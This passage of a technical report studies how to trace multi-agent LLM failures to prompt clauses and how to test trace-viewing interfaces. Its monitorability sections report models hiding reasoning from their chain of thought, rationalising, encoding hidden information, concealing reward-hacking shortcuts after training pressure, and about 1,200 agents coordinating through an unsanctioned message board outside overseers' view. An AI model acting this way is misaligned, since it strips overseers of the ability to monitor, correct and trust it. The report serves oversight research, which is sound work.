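| Refusing for safety | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All runs | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is reliable, and which one is better depends on the behaviour. Both do worse when other components separate the cause from the action. For ordinary tasks with such a gap, removing one component at a time found the primary cause in only 12% of runs. The cause in these runs is typically the user's request. The score is probably low because later steps repeat or act on the request, so the action remains likely even when the request is removed.

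The benchmark also treats a whole message as one component, so a method that correctly identified the system prompt as the cause would get full marks without pinpointing the responsible clause.

### When two clauses say the same thing

Repetition causes the same problem within a prompt. Suppose the agent Isabella cuts Teo while revising the draft, and four clauses in the prompt might explain this. The probability of any exact draft would be tiny, so the software compares only two choices, cutting Teo or keeping him. With all four clauses, the probability of cutting him is 90%. The other numbers, also invented, are:

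| Clause | Probability without it | Drop | Probability with it alone | Hold | Drop + Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Make the draft more vivid" | 75% | 0.18 | 15% | −1.79 | −1.61 |
| B: "Keep the cast small" | 88% | 0.02 | 66% | −0.31 | −0.29 |
| C: "Use as few characters as possible" | 87% | 0.03 | 70% | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| D: "Write in the past tense" | 90% | 0.00 | 5% | −2.89 | −2.89 |

The draft itself stays in the prompt for every calculation, because otherwise there would be nothing to revise.

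Judged by Drop alone, clause A looks most responsible, but deleting it would lower the probability of losing Teo only from 90% to 75%. Clauses B and C both seem harmless because when one is deleted, the other still has the same effect. Deleting both would lower the probability from 90% to 15%, a Drop of 1.79.

Hold exposes the duplicates, since either clause is nearly enough by itself, and the sum ranks C and B highest. But Hold underrates clauses that cause a problem only in combination, because each looks weak alone. Revealing the clauses in order doesn't solve the duplicate problem either, because most of the credit would go to whichever of B and C came first.

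The surest check is to remove clauses in groups. A specification with 120 clauses has 7,140 possible pairs, so testing every pair would be slow. An interface could use a language model to group clauses with similar meanings, then test each group as well as its members. ContextCite, a method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, removes random sets of passages, so it will sometimes remove both of two duplicate passages.

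The duplicates may also come from different layers. Suppose B is in the user's goal, and the orchestrator wrote C after reading it. If the user forks the run just before the revision and deletes only B, then C is still there and Teo will probably disappear again. If the user deletes B and reruns from the beginning, the orchestrator may never write C. The fork would therefore make it look as if B didn't cause the disappearance, even though B led the orchestrator to write C.

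The same text may also affect a model more or less strongly depending on who appears to have written it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on wrong claims in maths and logic problems that varied only whether a claim appeared as the model's own thought or as a message from another source. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. An interface that groups similar clauses should therefore still show where each one came from.

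### What an interface should show

Showing several candidates is safer than showing one. The best of Liu and colleagues' three small models ranked the labelled source first for 57% of questions, in its top three for 77%, and in its top five for 87%. A user can read five short clauses quickly. If two of them mean nearly the same thing, the interface should show them together and suggest changing both.

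The interface should offer separate choices such as "Which rule applied?" and "Where did this value come from?" instead of a single "Explain" button, because the right answer depends on the question.

For each candidate, the interface should show the original wording, its place in the specification, and the steps that connect it to the result. But a model can give convincing evidence for a wrong answer. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.7 out of 100 for supporting its answers with evidence but only 39.3 for locating the original error. Its explanations of how errors spread scored 84.9 for support but only 2.9 for reconstructing the actual connections between events. A user who checks only whether the quoted evidence is real would accept many wrong answers.

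Agreement between models gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' three models agreed on 38% of questions, and their shared answer was right 77% of the time. When they disagreed, the final answer was right 57% of the time. An interface could label each answer "three of three models agree" or "models disagree" and show the measured accuracy beside the label.

The interface also needs to let the judge name no clause, because a blank is more useful than a made-up cause. XAgen's judge can already answer "unsure" about a task's output, and a judge looking for causes should have the same option. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a judge leaves the error type blank when the evidence is insufficient, and a person reviews uncertain cases. The published counts include a type for 1,263 of 1,505 failures, so about one in six has no type.

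Sometimes the right answer is that an instruction is missing. Before blaming an agent for a failed check, *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests whether the agent contains every rule the check requires. If any rule is missing, it attributes the failure to whoever built the agent. Few users have a complete list of the rules their agents need, but an interface could at least include "no clause covers this" among the candidates.

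### Weighing speed against wrong answers

Using a model can save a lot of time. Annotators needed about 27 minutes per run for Who&When and 30 to 40 minutes for TRAIL. Liu and colleagues' system took about seven seconds per question, and the commercial models they tested took 11 to 37 seconds.

How much of this time a user saves depends on how long it takes to check the judge's suggestion and how often the judge is right. Suppose searching by hand takes 27 minutes, and checking a suggestion takes five minutes and always reveals whether it is right. With a judge that is right 39% of the time, like the best one on the Magentic-One runs, the user spends an average of 5 + 0.61 × 27, or about 21 minutes. With one that is right 86% of the time, the average is about nine minutes. Using a judge that is right less than about 19% of the time would take longer than searching by hand.

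A user who skips the check saves nearly all of the 27 minutes but, with the weaker judge, will act on a wrong answer 61% of the time. The mistake may be hard to notice because a failed run often succeeds on a rerun anyway. The user may then keep a useless instruction in the specification and leave the real fault in place.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that unreliable judgments are more useful when counted across many runs. Although GPT-4o often picked the wrong step, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One runs. A developer could use these counts to decide which role description to review first.

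Fault counts can also be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined thousands of successful attacks on agents and found that 84.9% arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test cases they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the figure mostly reflected how the benchmark was built. Similarly, an agent that takes most of the steps in a team will receive most of the blame, even if its instructions are no worse than the others'. The developer should compare each agent's number of faults with its number of steps before rewriting any instructions.

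Checking matters most when software applies the correction automatically. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that learns from its own failures. Where possible, the system replays a failure while changing only the model, only the written procedure and prompt, or only the tool. If it can't isolate the cause, it records several causes or "unknown". Without this check, the system could learn to work around a broken tool and would then apply that wrong lesson in every later run.

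## What a readable trace leaves out or gets wrong

A person or LLM judge looking for the responsible clause can read only what the trace contains. Agents may leave their reasons out of it or give false ones. They may also pass text to each other through a channel the software doesn't record. The trace of a run with many agents is too long to read unless a model summarises it, and the summary makes even a complete trace less reliable.

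### Reasoning that no agent wrote down

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may be the only record of why an orchestrator turned one instruction into another. Suppose the user asks for a short story and the orchestrator tells Isabella to "keep the cast small". If the orchestrator first wrote that a short story has no room for many characters, the reader can trace the instruction back to the user's request. Otherwise, the trace contains the request and the instruction but no reasoning that connects them.

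Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

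One of the tests measured the difficulty of the maths problems a model could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. The estimated limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Deciding to drop a character from a story surely takes less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a current model could probably do it without leaving a reason in the trace.

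Written reasoning will probably keep getting less useful to readers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes two abilities that contribute to this. The first, reasoning without a chain of thought, improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes in architecture. The second, controlling what the chain of thought contains, can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra already writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was not intentional.

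Models' control over their chains of thought has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little of it. By September, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out, OpenAI rated Astra's control "substantially higher" than that of two earlier models. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

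A developer may include such an instruction for innocent reasons. "Keep your reasoning brief" saves money, and "never mention the client's name" protects privacy, but either could remove words that someone later needs to trace a result. Mentioning monitoring may also reduce what agents write down, since OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Before adding such a clause, a developer could compare a few traces with and without it.

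Developers can also measure how much of their agents' reasoning is written down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the written reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its final output). If an agent's coverage is low, a reader knows not to expect its reasons in the trace. But the method uses difficult tasks that the model manages to solve, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will also write down its reasons for small decisions it could make without writing.

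When the reasoning is missing, the best remedy is the rerun test, which doesn't depend on the agent's stated reasons. Asking the agent why it kept the cast small is quicker, but the answer is new text written after the event. Written reasoning can still be useful. AISI considers monitoring valuable when unusual behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, so the chain of thought is probably a better guide to a long plan than to a one-line decision.

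### Stated reasons that differ from the real ones

A model's written reasoning may be easy to read and still not match how the model reached its decision. Davies and Bearman describe three forms of this problem, each with its own kind of test. The examples below illustrate each form using the story.

| Problem | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The agent has already settled on cutting Teo, then writes that he slows the plot | Add something that changes the decision and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
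| Scaffolding | The agent needs to write at length to reach its decision, but the words don't describe how it decided | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether performance drops as expected |
| Hidden encoding | The choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops |

No single test catches all of these. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's own scores showed some unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, although its more powerful models did better.

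Training can make a model's stated reasons differ from its real ones. Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without doing the task as intended. The run wasn't used to train any production model, so its results don't describe Argon itself.

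During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

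*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned of this effect over a year earlier, and of a less direct one. A model usually produces its reasoning and its final output with many of the same weights, so training it to write pleasing outputs could also change its reasoning. This may make the reasoning less honest even if the developer never penalises it.

Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty is the simplest precaution for companies that train models. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which for reasoning R and output O is:

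I(R; O) = H(O) − H(O | R)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(O | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an agent drops Teo from half of its drafts, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a draft includes him. Reading the reasoning removes that whole bit if the reasoning always reveals the choice, and none of it if it never does.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by training one against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to evade a particular monitor. But a rationalisation can also help predict the output. "Teo slows the plot, so I will cut him" predicts the cut perfectly, even if the real cause was an instruction to keep the cast small.

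Someone who can't retrain the model can still run the test for rationalisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user runs the revision ten times with the clause "Keep the cast small" and ten times without it. Teo disappears from nine drafts with the clause and two without it, so the clause clearly matters. Suppose also that the agent's reasoning mentions the clause in only three of the nine. Teo would probably have been cut from about two of the nine anyway, so the reasoning left out a real cause in at least about four of the other six. If this agent's reasoning doesn't mention a clause, that is only weak evidence that the clause had no effect.

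### Errors and omissions in summaries

A summary can introduce new mistakes, because a second model has to describe what the first one did. Graph of Trace's monitor got about 98% of its nodes right. When another model extracted plan steps from coding sessions, about a fifth of those steps weren't in the agents' text. The monitor's task was easier because it described one recently finished subtask at a time, while the other model had to find plans in ordinary prose.

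Even a low error rate matters in a long summary. If each sentence is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, a summary of 20 sentences has a 67% chance of containing no errors. At 80% per sentence, the chance is about 1%.

Neither figure covers important events that the model left out. Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to read the log to find them. They can also change the meaning of what remains, as in the run where an agent noted that its distances were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified. Agents' accounts of their own work need particular caution. Coding agents that departed further from their plans tended to write final reports that resembled the plan more than the log. DiLLS counted an unsuccessful step as progress when it relied on the orchestrator's own assessment.

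A good remedy is to tie every sentence of a summary to the logged actions that support it. For the story, with invented entries, an interface could check a summary like this:

| Summary sentence | Supporting action | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Isabella wrote a first draft from the plot." | Action 1 | The input contains the plot, and the output is a draft |
| "Carlos compared the draft with the character list." | Action 2 | The action exists, but its input doesn't contain the list |
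| "Every character appears in the final version." | None | The interface marks the sentence as unsupported |

A program can catch the last error because no action corresponds to the sentence. Catching the error about Carlos takes more work because someone has to open the action and compare it with the sentence. AgentGraph's links to log lines already make this comparison quick.

The interface should also list the actions that the summary doesn't mention. Here, the summary omits action 3, in which Isabella revised the draft, and that may be where the characters disappeared. The list would be long in a big run, but software could put file changes, failed calls and new instructions at the top.

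Some sentences can be generated without a language model. A program can report how many times an agent called a tool or which files changed, with no risk of an invented file. But a sentence can match the log and still be false. In one of the AgentStepper bugs, a tool reported success without changing the code, so the log would have supported the sentence "The agent corrected the code." To catch this, the interface has to link the sentence to the saved code as well as the log.

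When a model rewrites an agent's reasoning, the original wording should stay available. In a report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the subagents' original reasoning, presumably because the originals were hard to read, as Davies and Bearman note. A reader who doubts an interpretation can then compare the two. Users of commercial models often won't be able to see the original. Companies have reasons to withhold raw, unsummarised reasoning, since competitors could train on it, and Davies and Bearman recommend giving it only to qualified outsiders. The reasoning in a user's trace may therefore already be a summary.

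### Communication outside the recorded channels

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

An interface designed for isolated agents would show no connections between them. Someone who traced an agent's action back through that agent's instructions might find no basis for it and conclude that the agent had made up the idea, when it came from another agent.

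Ordinary teams can have a milder form of this problem, because agents often share files. Suppose Carlos saves the sentence "Teo adds nothing" in "notes.txt", and Isabella opens the file before revising the draft. A full trace of Isabella's work includes the sentence as a tool result. But if the software records links only for messages, the trace doesn't show that Carlos wrote it. The user might then rewrite Isabella's instructions even though the responsible clause is in Carlos's.

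Software can fill this gap by recording who wrote each version of a shared file and matching file names across all the agents' traces, much as AgentTrails matches them between tool calls. A recorder at the gateway between the agents and everything outside them can also capture traffic that the agents' own programs don't log. When a text has no known writer, the interface should label its origin as unknown instead of attributing it to the nearest agent.

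A trace omits any channel the developer didn't think to record, so a missing line between two agents means only that they didn't communicate through the recorded channels. If two supposedly separate agents use the same unusual phrase or invented name, the user should look for a common source, which may be innocent, such as a shared prompt or web page.

### Runs too large to read

Suppose each of 1,200 agents wrote as much as the whole team did in the baseball run. The combined log would contain about 7.6 million words:

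1,200 × 6,368 = 7,641,600 words

One person reading 240 words a minute would need about 530 hours to read it, or more than 13 weeks at 40 hours a week.

The estimate is rough, but the real incident suggests that it isn't absurd. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board. At the baseball run's average of about 90 words a message, that would be 6.3 million words, not counting anything the agents did elsewhere. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had 144 hours between them. Axios reports that one researcher, in an analysis of the incident, said agents produce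 too much activity for people to monitor realistically without more AI.

Some of the displays described earlier could cope with a run of this size, but they would hide a lot:

| Display | With 1,200 agents | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart from the configuration | Readable if many agents share a few roles | Which agent with a given role did something unusual |
| Graph that merges repeated steps | Readable if the steps have consistent names | The different instructions behind steps with the same name |
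| Graph with a node for every message | About 85,000 nodes, far too many to read | Little in principle, but nobody could find it |
| Timeline with a row for each agent | Less than one pixel per agent on a screen 1,080 pixels high | Single events, unless the user filters or zooms in |
| Layered summaries | Readable with enough layers | Rare events and minority behaviour |

Layered summaries can make a trace short enough to read, but they are likely to omit details. 100-word summaries of every agent would total 120,000 words and still take more than eight hours to read. If the software then wrote one 100-word summary for every 40 agents, a person could read the resulting 3,000 words in about 13 minutes. But each of those summaries would cover roughly 255,000 words of log and would be unlikely to include an instruction that only one agent received.

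Reading a sample doesn't solve this either. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 agents followed a harmful instruction and the user reads 50 logs chosen at random. This takes about 22 hours, and the sample still has a 60% chance of including none of the 12. A text search is much faster if the user knows what words to look for. An LLM judge can look for less specific signs, but if it wrongly flags 2% of the other agents, the user gets about 24 false alarms, twice the number of real cases.

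It is often more practical to start from one questionable result and follow the recorded links backwards, because the user then reads only the texts that could have contributed to that result. The search can still grow quickly. If every text is 90 words long and has three sources, going back four steps leads to as many as 120 texts, or about 45 minutes of reading. The search also fails wherever a link is missing, so a shared message board could stop it just before the relevant agent. The record must also be genuine, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in the METR investigation were spoofed.

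### Clear displays and misplaced trust

People may check less when a display looks clear and complete. The user studies described earlier give some indirect reason to worry about this. Developers were more confident in their findings with DiLLS than with the chronological log, but nobody knows whether the extra confidence was justified. Some participants in the XAgen study copied the judge's wording into their prompts. In the MDTRoom study, by contrast, the clearer display hardly changed clinicians' confidence.

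AI monitors can also fail when an agent's reasoning looks innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that this can happen when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Davies and Bearman add that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. People may react differently, but a well-written justification could plausibly persuade a tired user too.

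Davies and Bearman recommend comparing a monitor's performance when it sees only actions, only reasoning, or both, to learn how much the reasoning helps. They want one of the scenarios to contain biased reasoning, to test whether the explanation makes the monitor worse. Similarly, an interface can show the output and actions first, and the agent's explanation only on request. Most of the clinicians using MDTRoom already worked in roughly this order.

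Labels such as "completed" also need checking. Suppose a run has 100 steps, 20 of them faulty, and the model labels 15 of the faulty ones "failed" and everything else "completed". A user who opens only the "failed" steps will find 15 real problems and miss the other five, so the labels will seem excellent. Opening ten of the 85 "completed" steps at random gives a 47% chance of finding at least one of those five, and opening 20 gives a 75% chance. An interface could pick these random steps and ask the user to look at them before accepting the result.

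## Measuring whether an interface helps people find the responsible instruction

Random checks of "completed" steps may help people find the responsible clause, but only an experiment can show whether they do. Most published user studies of these interfaces did not measure this.

Two studies from 2026 came closer than most to measuring this. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, gave people an automatically written report on a failed coding run and scored whether they identified the root cause. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, had engineers revise an agent after reading a report on its traces, then measured how well the revised agent worked.

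| Study | Tool | People | What the researchers measured | Did people name the right clause? | Did the change work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | AgentCoord | 12 | Ratings | Not scored | Not scored |
| Lu and colleagues | AgentLens | 14 | Correct answers, time, ratings | Not asked | Not tested |
| Epperson and colleagues | AGDebugger | 6, then 8 | Error descriptions and preference, then task success and ratings | Not scored | Tested for messages in one run |
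| Wang, Koh and colleagues | XAgen | 8 | Ratings | Not scored | Not scored |
| Sheng and colleagues | DiLLS | 12 | Failures reported, agreement, confidence, workload | Not scored | Not tested |
| Hutter and Pradel | AgentStepper | 12 | Bugs identified, comprehension, workload | No, the bugs were in program code | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | AgentGUI | 8 | Correct answers, time, workload | Not asked | Not tested |
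| *From Watching to Steering* | VibeTrace | 20, then 8 | Correct answers and time, then usability | Not asked | Not scored |
| Joshi | Written report with a diagram | 20 | Root cause, time, confidence, experts' ratings of proposed fixes | Not asked | Not tested |
| Manglik and colleagues | Insights Generator | 12 and 16 | Agent's performance after people changed it | Not scored | Yes |

None of these studies asked people to pick the responsible clause and then checked whether they were right. Manglik and colleagues tested the repairs, but their engineers could change anything in the program and prompts around the model, so a better result doesn't show which change helped.

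User ratings are a reasonable measure for an early prototype. *TraceView* (2026), for example, reports a survey of five researchers on whether its display of repair agents' work was clear, and presents the answers only as design feedback.

### Why more findings or more confidence can mislead

A count of reported failures, such as the one in the DiLLS study, can rank a less accurate person higher. Suppose a run's specification has two faulty clauses. One person reports only those two. Another reports four clauses, only one of them faulty, and would go on to rewrite three sound ones. The second person would rank higher because the count includes incorrect reports.

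Confidence has a similar weakness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They rated explanations generated separately from the model's reasoning as the most helpful. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers. An interface that explains an agent's behaviour fluently could have the same effect on someone looking for a faulty instruction.

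Experts' ratings of a diagnosis may also be a poor measure of its usefulness. Manglik and colleagues asked 12 experts to rate the findings in two reports on an agent that edits spreadsheets. The findings from their own system averaged 4.25 out of 5, and those from a coding agent with helpers averaged 4.22. The experts hardly agreed with one another (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

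The repairs differed much more. Twelve professional engineers each had an hour and a half to improve the agent using one report, without knowing which system had produced it. The original agent solved 27.0% of 100 new tasks. The revised agents solved an average of 57.4% when engineers used the report from Insights Generator and 43.2% when they used the other system's report.

All six engineers in a group read the same report, so the gap may partly reflect one unusually good or bad report. On a harder set of professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the averages were 20.5% and 18.4%. The unmodified agent scored 19.4%, so neither report helped much there.

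### A test with a planted defect

A sounder test starts with a fault whose cause the researchers already know. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) analyses 125 students who had to name the faulty step in maths explanations with errors at known steps. *Beyond One Output* (2026) tests something closer to tracing. Forty people saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and judged which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

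For an agent team, the test could go like this:

1. **Choose a working specification.** The team should reliably complete the task with it. Suppose the specification for a story has ten clauses, and one of them is "Give every character at least one scene".
2. **Plant one defect.** Change that clause to "Give the main character every scene", and leave the other nine alone. The mistake is plausible, and a program can check whether Teo is still in the story.
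3. **Confirm the cause.** Run both versions 20 times. Say Teo appears in 19 stories with the original clause and three with the changed one.
4. **Look for rival causes.** Remove each of the other nine clauses from the faulty version in turn, with five runs each. If removing one of them also brings Teo back, either accept both clauses as correct answers or discard the case.
5. **Pick a failed run at random.** Choosing the clearest one would make the task easier than it is in practice.
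6. **Assign participants at random.** Everyone gets the specification, the story and the same recorded run. Half of them see the run in the new interface and half in a good searchable log.
7. **Collect an answer and a repair.** Each person names one clause, or answers "no clause", and then rewrites whatever they think needs changing.
8. **Score the answer, the time and the repair separately.**

Steps 3 and 4 take 85 runs per case, but without them the answer marked as correct may be wrong. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes one part of a prompt at a time and counts how often the model's answer changes. One prompt contains a word problem about a jigsaw puzzle and an odd instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. The model ignored that instruction in all five samples, and removing it changed none of the answers. A person asked to name the influential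 part would probably wrongly pick the odd instruction.

Other researchers have developed useful precautions for planting faults in tools. In *SSCBench* (2026), an agent gets a faulty version of a task only if it has already solved the clean version, so its ordinary failures don't count as effects of the fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a program that saves the real responses of an agent's tools, then replays them with exactly one changed. Replaying saved responses would also help when testing a planted clause, but the clause may lead an agent to make a request that has no saved response.

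The scoring should distinguish the place where a fault appears from its cause. *AgentTrace* (2026) analyses 173 wrong answers from a language model trying to identify root causes. In 47.4% of them, the model picked the step where the error appeared. In the story test, one participant might point to the draft without Teo, another to an orchestrator's message telling Isabella to stay with Mara, and a third to the planted clause. The second answer is much more useful than the first, but only the third identifies what the user should change.

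With ten clauses, a random guess is right 10% of the time. The real baseline may be higher, because a badly worded clause can stand out even to someone who never opens the run. A small pilot would show whether this happens and whether the cases are too easy, as they were in *ReTrace* (2025). Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text and 16 or 17 of 18 with the two visual displays, which left almost no room for improvement.

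To measure speed, the researchers could report the share of each group that had named the right clause after five, ten and 15 minutes. Averaging only the times of correct answers would favour an interface that makes slower participants give up.

A study can include repairs without lengthening the session. Sheng and colleagues left them out because debugging takes too long, but software can run each participant's new wording ten times after the person has gone home. The software should also try the wording on other stories, because someone who adds "Teo must appear" to an unrelated clause will repair this story without having found the fault, and a different character will be missing from the next one.

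### Runs with no faulty clause

Some runs should have no planted defect. Otherwise, participants learn that a clause is always at fault, and the study can't measure how often they blame a sound clause. In the maths study, only one in ten explanations was correct, so a student who marked every explanation as wrong would have been right 90% of the time.

Runs with a good result are one kind of control. A harder kind is a run with a bad result caused by something other than a faulty clause, such as a search tool that returned an empty page. Experimenters should tell participants that some runs have no faulty clause, but not how many.

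These controls can reverse a comparison. Suppose people using interface A name the right clause in 80% of the planted cases but blame a clause in 60% of the controls. With interface B, the figures are 70% and 10%. If half of the runs that users question in practice have no faulty clause, then out of 100 runs:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right clause named, out of 50 | 40 | 35 |
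| No clause blamed, out of 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |

A few controls aren't enough to show that false accusations are rare. If participants judge 30 controls and never blame a clause, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose 50% of people find the planted clause with the log and 80% find it with the interface. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the power), and a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level). With separate groups and one case per person, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

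n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.8, and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. The result is:

n = (1.322 + 0.539)² / 0.09 ≈ 38.5

The study therefore needs 39 people per group, or 78 in total. Most of the studies in the table had between 6 and 14 participants altogether.

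Hutter and Pradel used two separate groups of six participants, balanced by experience. If each participant worked on one case, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would detect a difference between 50% and 80% correct answers only about 3% of the time. Even a result of six correct answers in one group and two in the other would fall just short of significance.

Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the agents, and the remaining participants did two bug cases each. They describe AgentStepper's advantage on these bugs as statistically significant. But Fisher's exact test on the combined attempts, 6 of 10 with the tool against 2 of 12 without it, gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the tool made no difference, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. This p-value is slightly too low, because the test treats two attempts by one person as independent.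 The result is promising but needs repeating with more people.

A small number of participants can be enough when each person's score is precise. Manglik and colleagues tested every spreadsheet agent that engineers revised three times on 100 tasks, so each engineer contributed far more information than a single right or wrong answer. Rerunning participants' repairs many times would also provide more information about each person.

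### Using each person more than once

Most of the published studies used a within-subject design, in which each person tries both interfaces. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in skill. Only the people who succeed with one interface and fail with the other help show which is better. If 40% succeed only with the new interface and 10% only with the log, the test needs about 42 people, compared with 78 if each person tried only one interface. If a person's two results tend to be similar, so that the figures are 35% and 5%, it needs about 33.

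People can't search afresh for a planted clause they have already looked for, so each person needs a different case for each interface. The order of the interfaces matters too, because finding one planted clause teaches people what to look for next. Zhao and colleagues handled both problems well by starting half of their eight participants with AgentGUI and having exactly two people see each recorded run in each interface.

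The researchers also used an exact test for paired results. With eight people, the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, which requires all eight to do better with the same interface. All eight were faster with the same interface on questions about how an agent had spent its time. This is good evidence even from a small group, but it concerns looking up facts rather than finding the responsible instruction.

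Giving each person several cases helps as well, but six answers from one person aren't worth as much as one answer each from six people. With separate groups, the number of people needed per group is roughly:

n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

In this formula, n is the 39 people per group from the earlier calculation, m is the number of cases per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With six cases and ρ = 0.2, the study needs 39 × 2 / 6 = 13 people per group, or 26 in total. That is a third of the original 78 but still about twice the maximum of 14 in the earlier studies. If ρ were 1, extra cases would add nothing, and the study would still need 39 people per group.

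The cases should also differ from one another. The AGDebugger study used two failed runs, the DiLLS study four, and the AgentStepper study two bugs. More participants would make the results for those cases more certain but couldn't show whether an interface also helps with other faults.

### What to compare the interface with

A poor enough alternative can make almost any interface look good. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports that five people using a command-line viewer answered only 2 of 25 questions about agent runs correctly. But everyone used the command-line viewer and the new viewer in the same order, and the questions favoured visual search, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison can't show how the new viewer would perform on other questions or against a better alternative.

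The right baseline depends on what the researchers want to know:

| Baseline | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Specification and result, with no run | Whether people need the trace at all |
| Searchable text log, with the specification beside it | Whether the display helps |
| Commercial trace viewer | Whether the interface improves on what developers can already buy |
| Chatbot that can read the log and specification | Whether people need a special interface |

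Researchers seldom include a comparison group that receives neither traces nor a report, but one can show how much improvement happens without them. In another experiment, Manglik and colleagues had a coding agent improve the spreadsheet agent automatically. With reports from Insights Generator, the pass rate rose from 41–44% to 84%. A coding agent that received neither traces nor a report reached 78%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on any diagnosis. The human study had no such comparison group, and some of the engineers' improvement may also have come just from reading and tidying the agent's instructions.

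When the baseline is the log or the commercial viewer, both groups should have the same information and similar training. Otherwise, the study may only show that a prompt is easier to find when it is on the screen. The DiLLS baseline handled this well because it replaced only the layered views and kept the rest of the interface.

A chatbot is now probably the most important baseline, since many users would paste a log into one before installing anything. Joshi's study is a rare example. Each of the 20 participants saw one failure as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with Joshi's report:

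| Root cause identified | Raw trace | Chatbot | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical participants | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical participants | 18% | 52% | 76% |

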